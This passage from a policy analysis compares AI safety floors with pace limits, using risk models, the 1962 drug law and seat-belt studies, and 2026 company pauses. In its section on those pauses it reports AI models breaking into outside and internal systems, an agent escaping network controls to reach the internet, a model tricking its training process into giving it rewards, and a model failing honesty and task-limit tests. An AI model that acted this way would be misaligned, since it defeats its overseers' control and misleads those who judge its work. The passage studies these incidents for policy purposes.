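When u is 10 percent, the two rules do almost equally well, and together they do much better than either alone. The floor removes all the risk from skipped precautions but doesn't reduce the risk from unfamiliar hazards. The pace limit cuts that second risk roughly in half. It has no effect on skipped precautions, so even an endless wait between steps would leave an 18.5 percent risk over the five steps if developers kept skipping a fifth of the precautions they knew about.

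When u is 1 percent, the floor reduces the risk from 21.3 to 3.5 percent, while the pace limit triples the development time and barely reduces the risk. When u is 20 percent, the pace limit is clearly better. With these values of k, s and T, the two rules are equally good when u is about 11 percent.

The choice therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from hazards that known precautions do not address. Two people who accept the same formula and agree about how companies behave could still recommend different laws if one thinks u is 1 percent and the other thinks it is 20 percent. More information about corner-cutting would not settle their disagreement, because corner-cutting affects s and is not evidence about u.

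The choice between the two rules also depends on how careful developers already are. If they took 95 percent of known precautions without a law, the floor would correct little, and the pace limit would be better whenever u was above about 3 percent. The case for a floor over a pace limit is therefore stronger the more careless today's companies are, and weaker if they already follow best practice.

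### When a rule changes both numbers

So far, each rule has changed only one number, but a company that has met a strict legal standard may feel safe enough to move faster. If the floor raises s to 1 but companies respond by cutting the time between steps from four months to one, the risk over five steps is 38.3 percent when u is 10 percent. That is lower than the 43.8 percent with no rule, but the faster pace cancels more than half of the floor's benefit. When u is 20 percent, the same response leaves the risk at 63.8 percent, slightly higher than without the floor.

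A pace limit might lead companies to skip fewer precautions. Based on the model of Han and colleagues, a company has less reason to skip them if doing so no longer lets it get ahead. If s rose from 0.8 to 0.9 under the pace limit, the risk with u at 10 percent would fall from 32.4 to 25.1 percent, which is lower than under the floor. Both responses are possible, and the example cannot show how strong either would be.

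*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose their own speed in response to the rules. Three labs divide their compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys what all three stand to gain, but a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Each lab also considers only a third of the danger it creates, because the rest falls on its rivals.

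Without a rule on speed, the labs spend half their compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety. They complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes that probability from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and treats it as the upper end of a range.

If every lab must devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent. The labs respond to the lower danger by putting the remaining 75 percent into capability research, leaving nothing for customers. A common limit on capability research, with safety still at 5 percent, reduces the chance to about 6 percent. Both rules together reduce it to 4.1 percent.

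The labs' extra speed explains only part of the floor's weak result. In a related calculation, Gan assumes that safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If the labs kept to their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent, so the extra speed cancels about a quarter of the gain.

The pace limit performs so well partly because it is extreme. Under it, the labs would spend only 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research, and the takeoff would last 69 months. If the rule could delay the takeoff by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent, compared with 53.6 percent under the safety requirement. A moderate pace limit and a demanding safety requirement therefore have broadly similar effects here, as in the example with u at 10 percent.

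Gan's model also has no ready-made precautions for a careless lab to skip. Safety spending funds research, which takes time to produce results. These assumptions favor pace limits, much as those of Armstrong and colleagues favor floors. The probabilities come from a scenario, so they illustrate how the forces interact but do not predict what either law would achieve.

### What the example leaves out

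The worked example counts only the danger of each step and leaves out the other kind that Gan distinguishes, the danger of each month in which a capable model is in use. Five steps take 20 months at the faster pace and five years at the slower one, so the formula omits any risk from the additional 40 months.

Comparing the rules over the same number of steps also does not show how much the pace limit delays development. After 20 months, developers under the pace limit would have completed one step, with a 7.5 percent risk when u is 10 percent. Under the floor they would have completed all five, with a 31.0 percent risk. A government that mainly wants to avoid disaster in the next two years should care about that difference. But developers under the pace limit would have much less capable AI and four steps left to complete.

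The formula treats every step alike, though later steps are probably more dangerous. On the other hand, researchers in the example start again at each step, when what they learn before one step should help with the next. The rate of learning is also an assumption.

The example leaves out the benefits of AI, which the pace limit delays, and rivals outside the law's reach, who could continue at the old pace without the precautions. It also counts every disaster equally, though lawmakers should give more weight to a failure that kills everybody than to one that costs a billion dollars.

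Finally, the example assumes that both rules work perfectly. A regulator would have to identify every known precaution and make sure that companies take it, or detect every attempt to advance early. If each rule achieves only half of the intended change and u is 10 percent, a floor that raises s to 0.9 leaves a risk of 37.7 percent over five steps, and a pace limit that raises T to eight months leaves 37.4 percent. The choice between them then depends less on the theory of the race than on which rule a government can enforce better.

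## Whether strict safety rules also slow development

In the worked example, a floor changes how many precautions developers take and a pace limit changes how long they wait. Real precautions also take time, so a floor may slow development too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in August 2026 that pacing doesn't mean a fixed delay, and that companies should have "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they must. On that view, a strict enough floor already paces AI development. Supporters of pace limits reply that a company can meet the standard and then continue as fast as before. How much a floor slows development depends largely on whether meeting it delays a company once or with every new model.

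### Where the time goes

Some precautions use computing power. Since August 2026 OpenAI has run automated monitors on its stronger models whenever they use tools during evaluations or *reinforcement learning* (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers.

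Suppose a law increased all the computing a developer needed by 20 percent. Epoch AI's estimate, which covers fourteen years, implies that computing for the top models grows about 4.5 times a year. At that rate, a developer would have the extra computing in about six weeks. It would stay six weeks behind its original schedule but advance just as fast. Progress would slow only if the added percentage kept rising from one generation of models to the next.

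Lost time seems to matter more than money. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of its size. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research", because its engineers had to rebuild the systems in which it trains and tests models.

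Skilled people are harder to add than chips. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This loss was also temporary, since by early summer most of the teams had met the strict criteria required to resume that work.

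Waiting for approval can slow development or only delay releases. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and a regulator takes two months to review each one. If the company can build the next model during the review, it still releases three models a year, each two months late. If it has to wait until the review ends, it releases only two, so development slows by a third. This slowdown becomes more likely as companies use each model to help build the next, and if the law requires approval before training or internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two safety reviews the company already requires, one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

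A failed test delays development for as long as the repair takes, and the delay has no obvious limit if nobody knows how to fix the problem. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that its model Mythos Preview was learning to trick its training process into giving it rewards. The company threw away three days of training, corrected the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

### How a floor might speed development up

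A hospital or a bank may hesitate to give important work to a model that might break into somebody else's computers. A credible safety test would make such customers more willing to buy, and their payments would fund larger training runs. Investors might also prefer clear rules to the risk of a sudden government order like the one that interrupted Anthropic's sales in June. These effects are plausible, but there is little evidence of how large they are in AI. Safeguards can also put customers off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's safety checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including work not directly related to cybersecurity.

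A cautious company may also treat a safety floor as sufficient. OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies continue to develop more capable models without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It says it now has to decide whether to pause, for example, without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. A company in that position might take more time than a law would require, but once the law existed, it could do the minimum and continue development.

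Some safety work improves the product directly. When Anthropic reviewed the tasks it used for reinforcement learning in April, it found problems with more than 10 percent of them. Some rewarded cheating, and others were broken. A model learns little from a broken task, so the repairs probably made training more efficient as well as safer.

Finally, companies may take more risks because they feel protected. In Gan's model, labs did this by speeding up when safety research became more productive. Nobody has clearly observed this in AI companies, and the best-known evidence comes from drivers.

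### When a floor becomes a pace limit

A safety floor acts as a pace limit when no developer yet knows how to meet it, even if the statute doesn't mention a date or a number of operations. The law then stops the regulated activity at every company, including the richest and most careful, until researchers find a method. Once somebody knows how to meet the floor, the others can usually comply by spending money and time.

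Whether a safety rule also slows development can depend on how much rigour it requires. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally each document would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence, of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. But OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A law requiring the documents OpenAI can write today would let training continue, while a law requiring the rigour of a nuclear safety case would probably stop it.

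Testing has the same problem. After Claude models broke into outside systems during evaluations, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests, but says it is still difficult to find the most worrying behaviour reliably. For now, a developer probably couldn't comply with a law requiring proof that its tests would catch such behaviour.

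A safety rule can also become a limit on pace without any change in its wording. OpenAI suggests that the first capability threshold in a common standard should depend on whether people can monitor the models, and it finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Developers might meet a monitoring requirement easily for several generations of models and then be unable to meet it at all.

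How much an unattainable safety floor slows AI depends on which activities the law covers and who bears the burden of proof. If the law covers only public release, a company can keep training models and using them internally, though it loses the revenue from selling them. If the law covers training, it stops capabilities from growing. The floor becomes a pace limit only if the developer has to show that the model is safe, or if an inconclusive result counts as a failure.

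Under such a floor, unlike an ordinary pause, a company can resume development as soon as it finds a way to comply. This gives companies a strong reason to pay for the necessary research, but also to lobby for an easier standard. If only one company can comply, the rule doesn't limit pace across the industry, because the leader carries on while its rivals wait.

### The companies' own pauses in 2026

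No law imposed a floor this strict in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic raised their own requirements several times and stopped some of their work to meet them.

The first pauses at OpenAI followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. The models, which were running with some safeguards reduced, had also broken into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On July 30 it reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems. An outside evaluator's test environment had been open to the internet by mistake.

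OpenAI had a second reason for caution in August, when it found signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It slowed work on the model on August 7. This may have been the first time a leading developer agreed to slow one of its own models over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Another escape followed on September 20, when an agent in training that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted most work with its best models and set teams of agents to attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over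 security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet.

A week after that escape, OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it had failed the company's tests for honesty about its own actions and for staying within the limits of its task. In November, Anthropic announced the longest delay of the year, which affected *pretraining*, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had raised its standards and did not yet meet them.

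| Date (2026) | What stopped | Length | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Changes to Anthropic's RL tasks | About a month | Flawed tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them | Anthropic |
| After the July break-in | OpenAI's RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | To secure research systems and extend monitoring | OpenAI |
| Until August 28 | OpenAI's largest planned RL run | More than two weeks | To establish stricter safety and security requirements first | OpenAI |
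| August | Anthropic's higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | "Several weeks" | To build monitors that detect attempts to escape | Anthropic |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI's RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | An agent had reached the internet | The Tribune |
| From September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | The model failed safety and alignment tests | Rai |
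| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | To protect model weights and improve alignment | StanislavKrym |

Engineers knew how to meet most of these requirements, such as isolating a computer from the internet, so work resumed within weeks. In the clearest case, OpenAI first suspected on August 7 that its model Astra had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability that requires stronger safeguards under the company's safety framework. It confirmed this on September 1 and released the model on September 3, so the process took 27 days. OpenAI had written the requirement and judged its own compliance, and an outside regulator might have taken longer.

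With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI came closer to facing a requirement that nobody knew how to meet. The model's predecessor had passed, so some models could meet the standard. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between persisting on hard tasks and respecting limits, which suggests that more capable models may keep facing this problem. Even so, OpenAI lost only part of its work. It hoped to reuse the base model for further RL, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Altman described the decision to pull the model as the normal course of business.

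In November OpenAI said that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". This is direct evidence from a developer that safety floors cause delays, although a company under public criticism has a reason to advertise its caution. The statement also covers only releases, and a company can release fewer models while its internal ones improve as fast as ever.

In addition to the six-week delay, Anthropic diverted staff from other work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks can be enough for a company to lose its lead, but it is much less significant for people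 outside the industry who need time to prepare for more capable AI.

### Why the pauses settle little

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines the results of many AI tests into a single score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Astra was on trend or slightly above it despite OpenAI's August pauses, which seems to support the claim that safety floors don't stop the race to develop more capable AI.

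But the pauses were too short to show up in the index. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress comes to about half a point, and 11 days to about 0.4 points. Two editions of Epoch's table give the same older model, OpenAI's o1, scores that differ by 0.4 points. Anthropic's six weeks would come to only about 1.6 points, and a new model can easily land that far above or below the trend for other reasons.

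The timing is also wrong, because the large runs that OpenAI held back in August were for future versions of Astra, and any loss would appear in those later models. The index also tracks the best model from any company, so the top score may keep rising on schedule if OpenAI stops and Anthropic continues. Mowshowitz noted that the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic in a strong position with its model Opus 5.5. A law would hold back both companies at once, and a pause by one cannot show what effect that would have.

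Nor does anyone know how fast AI would have advanced without the pauses. OpenAI described capabilities as "rapidly accelerating" that summer. If so, progress that matched the old trend could mean that the pauses offset some of the acceleration or that they had no effect.

The companies also chose these pauses themselves and could end them at any time. Axios points out that Anthropic once promised to stop training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February. The pauses of 2026 therefore show what companies will accept voluntarily, and a statute could require much more. Evidence about rules that companies could not waive has to come from older industries.

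### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and could begin selling it if the agency did not object in time. The Gottheimer bill treats a missed deadline in the same way. Congress changed the drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Companies then had to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, and could not sell it until the agency approved it.

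The economist Sam Peltzman measured the effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, published in 1973. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated how the number of new drugs depended on conditions such as the size of the market. He then projected about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies introduced only about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall, roughly 60 percent, to the law. He also found little sign that the law had kept ineffective drugs off the market, and he estimated the net loss to patients as equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

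Later researchers accepted that the law had slowed innovation but doubted that it explained the whole decline in new drugs, which had started before 1962. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, published in 1978 by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas, compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and other causes account for the rest of the increase. Britain also tightened its rules after thalidomide, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation. A simple count of new drugs is also a weak measure of innovation because it gives a major cure the same weight as a slight variation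 on an existing pill.

Drug companies knew how to run the trials that the 1962 rules required, so those rules never met the condition for a complete halt. The rules still appear to have slowed the industry severely by adding cost and delay. This is the best evidence against the claim that a safety floor leaves the pace of development unchanged.

The effect probably wouldn't be the same size for AI. A drug trial takes years partly because patients' bodies respond slowly, while a developer can run thousands of tests on a model in a few days. The main AI proposals also lack the drug law's strict burden of proof. And an AI company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, whereas a drug company earns almost nothing from a drug it cannot sell. A drug-style law would slow AI capabilities about as much as it slowed new drugs only if it covered training and internal use as well as sales,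 and the tests took a comparable share of development time.

### Seat belts and faster driving

Peltzman's second study, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), concerns people who take more risks because they feel protected. From the late 1960s, federal rules required American cars to have seat belts, padded dashboards, steering columns that absorb the force of a crash, and other safety features. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these features. Peltzman used data from before the rules to predict later death rates, then compared the predictions with the actual rates. He concluded that the rules had not reduced total deaths. His data over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents, as if drivers had used the extra protection to drive faster or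 less carefully. A comparison between states did not show the same pattern.

This result has held up less well than the one about drugs. Leon Robertson objected in 1977 that Peltzman had counted motorcyclists together with pedestrians at a time when motorcycling was growing quickly. Using records of individual vehicles, Robertson later estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), a study of state laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government claimed. They found no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless. Some drivers may respond as Peltzman described, but the response is evidently too small to cancel the benefit.

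AI companies might respond more strongly than drivers. A driver who arrives five minutes earlier gains very little, while a company that finishes first may gain a large market. Companies also weigh safety against speed deliberately, whereas many drivers may hardly notice a padded dashboard. But an inspector can watch a few companies much more closely than the police can watch millions of drivers.

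How a developer responds to a safety rule should also depend on whom the rule protects. A seat belt protects the driver, who chooses the speed, while pedestrians bear the risk of faster driving. A rule that prevents the theft of model weights similarly protects the developer, so it might well encourage the company to build more valuable and more dangerous models. A rule that requires testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons mainly protects the public, so it gives the company less reason to speed up, unless passing the test also protects it from lawsuits.

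## Whether slowing down reduces the danger or postpones it

Strict safety floors and pace limits can both delay more capable AI, but the delay makes AI safer only if people use the time well. If they don't, the same dangerous system arrives later. People alive today would gain some time, which is worth something, but that is a much weaker reason for a law than a lasting reduction in risk.

### Learning by using and learning by waiting

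People can learn about a new technology by using it or building a larger version. They can also keep it at its present scale while side effects appear and researchers study what already exists. Using it or scaling it up risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits.

Suppose a technology will be useful for two years. At full scale it brings society a benefit of 10 a year if it is safe and a loss of 30 a year if it is harmful, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. It has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Introducing it at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year on average, or 4 in total. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe, society should wait, because using it in the second year only if it is safe is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

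If the answer can be learned only through use, waiting a year reveals nothing and cuts the total from 4, at full speed, to 2. Spending the first year at a tenth of full scale would be better. If that trial provides the answer, the total is 7.6, higher than under either alternative, even though society is stuck with the small version if it proves harmful.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. A single firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. Its benefit or harm grows with scale. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it escapes some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. In the example above, a firm that bore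 only a third of the harm would value immediate use at 12 and waiting at 8, so it would go ahead even though society would prefer to wait.

The regulator can tax the firm or forbid it to exceed a certain level. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, which is a maximum level for each period, with no tax below it and a ban above it. The regulator sets the maximum at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information. The limit rises when the evidence is reassuring and otherwise stays the same. A compute cap could work this way, but only if someone revised it as evidence came in.

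Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in Theorem 1 that when a regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how much the firm likes risk, no scheme of taxes and bans gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can do no better than steer the technology itself, and the speed limit does at least as well. If the firm knows more, it may choose to go slower than the limit. Because the firm likes risk more than society does, any news bad enough to slow it down would also make society want it to slow down.

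A regulator may announce a tax and later have good reason to drop it, and a firm that expects this will behave differently from the start. Theorem 2 shows that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only scheme that both gives the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. But the model assumes that the regulator always wants what is best for society, so the theorem does not cover officials who give way to lobbying.

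These results support a speed limit as a form of regulation, but they don't show how low the limit should be. A regulator that saw little danger, or expected to learn little by waiting, might set it too high to slow anyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face break-in. A policy with the best worst-case outcome may do worse on average, because it holds back a firm that has good private evidence of safety. The model includes only one firm and one regulator, so it doesn't cover rivals, including foreign ones that ignore the limit.

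In the model described so far, waiting only reveals whether the technology is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo also describe an extension in which people can make a bad technology good, for instance through safety research or new institutions. Slowing down can then reduce the danger, not just postpone it. If researchers had a 10 percent chance each year of making a dangerous technology safe, they would have a 41 percent chance of doing so within five years. If they had no chance, five more years would at best reveal the danger.

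The extension assumes that larger scale never makes the repair easier. This is disputed in AI, because stronger models are harder to control but may also be more useful for research on controlling them.

### What the time would be for

Amodei wants developers to spend the extra year or two he hopes for on alignment. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, gave a longer list of uses for the time, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He wants better interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), stronger controls on models, and outside auditors well practised at overseeing companies. He would also investigate individual incidents in depth, automate alignment research and prepare society for biological threats.

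Some of these jobs mainly need time and money. Auditors can gain experience and a country can prepare for a biological attack without further progress in AI. Other jobs, such as studying skilled deception or automating alignment research, need capable models.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that both time and strong models matter. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had been training models for months with access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the break-in. Weaker agents might never have exploited the board in a way that anyone noticed, so capable models revealed a weakness. But OpenAI learned nothing about it in the months before the attack, because nobody was looking in the right place. Anthropic's backlog of flawed training tasks in April was a clearer case of having too little time.

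Engineers could fix most of these faults once they had found them, so the incidents are poor evidence about whether an extra year or two would be enough to control systems much more capable than people.

If researchers need both strong models and time, a slowdown should come when the models are strong. The AI Futures Project argues that time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when speed is most dangerous and AI can do more of the safety work. On this basis, it criticizes its own proposal to fix the share of compute that companies may spend on capabilities, because most of the time gained would come while models were still fairly weak. Its nine-month rule would instead cause less delay early and more later.

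The Project's scenario, *AI 2040*, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's summary of an interview with the Project's Daniel Kokotajlo, development pauses in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top experts, so that alignment work can catch up. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, though not in three months, and the pause could continue indefinitely. The plan allows much more capable AI than the draft treaty does, in exchange for better AI research assistants, if people can trust the assistants' work.

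The length of the delay may matter less than how companies use it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defence of the plan behind that scenario, treats safety effort and how much developers can sacrifice for safety as more important goals than time alone. A company that isn't afraid of being overtaken can choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. But if companies expect to race again as soon as a pause ends, they may spend it preparing, and the AI Futures Project warns that they could use it to generate training data for later.

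The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, makes a case for pacing that doesn't depend on a breakthrough in alignment. Human researchers worked slowly enough that people had time between new models to test new abilities and strengthen their defences. A pace limit would restore the time that automated research would take away. This benefit is more modest than solving alignment but more dependable, because software maintainers already know how to fix the flaws that a new model finds.

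### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Even if researchers use the time well, the end of a pause could be dangerous. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an *overhang* as the extent to which leading developers could quickly increase capabilities if they were allowed to. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates the danger with an imaginary five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities that is then completely lifted. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train far larger models as soon as it ended, and capabilities might jump to where they would have been without it. Researchers would then have little chance to study the models in between.

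The size of the jump depends mostly on how many chips people buy during the ban. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year, so the same money would buy 3.7 times as much computing after five years. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and better chips explain only a small part of that. If that growth continued for five years, the compute used would increase about 3,000 times.

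A ban on large training runs would remove one reason to buy chips, but companies would still want them to serve customers. Many chips are also outside the leading laboratories, and developers could try to rent or buy some of them after a ban. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world total is equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

History gives little support to the worry. The overhang post found no clear examples in other technologies. A commenter on the post proposed the American navy between the world wars, when treaties restricted warships. Figures for naval tonnage seem to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. The approach of another war could also explain the rapid shipbuilding. But a reader replying on the AI Impacts blog gave a good reason AI might be an exception. Progress in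 most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, so little accumulates during a halt. AI may instead be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anybody trains a frontier model.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the worry to the AI Futures Project's plan. From about 2030 the plan pauses improvements in AI software but lets the stock of chips grow to about 100 times its original size by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040. The Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make runaway recursive self-improvement about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year without the plan could therefore take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

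How much this matters depends on the danger without a pause. As Forethought points out, someone who thinks a runaway process is 99 percent likely to kill everyone has little more to fear from a faster one. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, and expects that a shortage of compute would prevent any runaway, could reasonably think the stockpile greatly increases the danger.

One remedy is to lift a limit gradually. The imaginary ban ends all at once, but a regulator using an adaptive speed limit could let developers use the accumulated chips in stages and test the models at each stage. This works only while the regulator remains in control, so it fails if the agreement collapses.

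The other remedy is to stop the chips from accumulating. Forethought leans towards banning new chip plants and computing facilities, and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. The drawback is that scarce hardware pushes developers away from large models that reason in readable text and towards smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. Forethought isn't sure which danger is greater. It would limit hardware first because a government can allow more data centres later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones already built.

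According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, very large data centres usually take several years to build, and a major upgrade to a chip plant takes about two. If a law prevented construction during a pause, developers could not make up the lost growth as soon as the pause ended. Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centres would have had some of this effect, but only in the United States.

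### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

A fixed compute cap weakens as better algorithms and data get more capability out of each operation. Researchers measure this with *effective compute*, the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, a fixed cap permits ten times as much effective compute after ln 10 / ln r years, and a hundred times as much after twice that time.

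Estimates of r differ widely. The usual figure is about 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the results.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Years until a fixed cap permits 10 times the effective compute | Years until it permits 100 times |
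|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The FRONTIER Act's trigger is 10²⁶ operations. At the sixfold rate, a developer obeying the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations could, after 2.6 years, train a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ at the start of that period. Scher and colleagues warn that models trained at their cap may already be much more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

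### What the estimates measure

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the results of many tests on a single scale of capability. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute raises capability, then attributes the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms and data. The three families contain only twelve models in total and give very different answers, so the estimate of 6 has a range of 1 to 50. Tracking the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models gives a central estimate of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

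The same work directly estimates the effect of freezing training compute. Frontier models have been gaining about 0.55 points a year on its scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, they would still gain about 0.3 points a year, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, a freeze would therefore slow progress by a little under half.

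MIRI uses a simpler method. For each level on a published index of AI capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and measures how quickly the compute needed fell between 2023 and 2025. The results range from about a twofold fall per year at one level to nearly 30,000-fold at another, which shows how much a few unusual models can distort them. MIRI's best overall guess is a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

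In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, critics argued that the method overstates the gains. Newer models may do better on tests because their developers trained them with those tests in mind. Many also compute for longer before answering, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. Still, one critic who called the method unreliable made a forecast for a particular model that implied a thirteenfold fall in the training compute needed for a given capability in one year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a similar estimate of about tenfold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50.

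MIRI's figures measure how quickly followers can match, with less compute, what somebody else has already achieved. Followers know that the result is possible, and they can use *distillation*, training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Under a worldwide cap, developers could still match the best existing models with less compute, but they would have no stronger new model to copy. Rates of 16 or 60 therefore probably overestimate how fast the world could move beyond its starting point under a cap. They are more relevant to how fast an existing dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking, becomes cheap enough for many people to reproduce.

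Efficiency might also improve more slowly once compute stops growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models to see how much each had contributed, and added estimates from other research. At small scale, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

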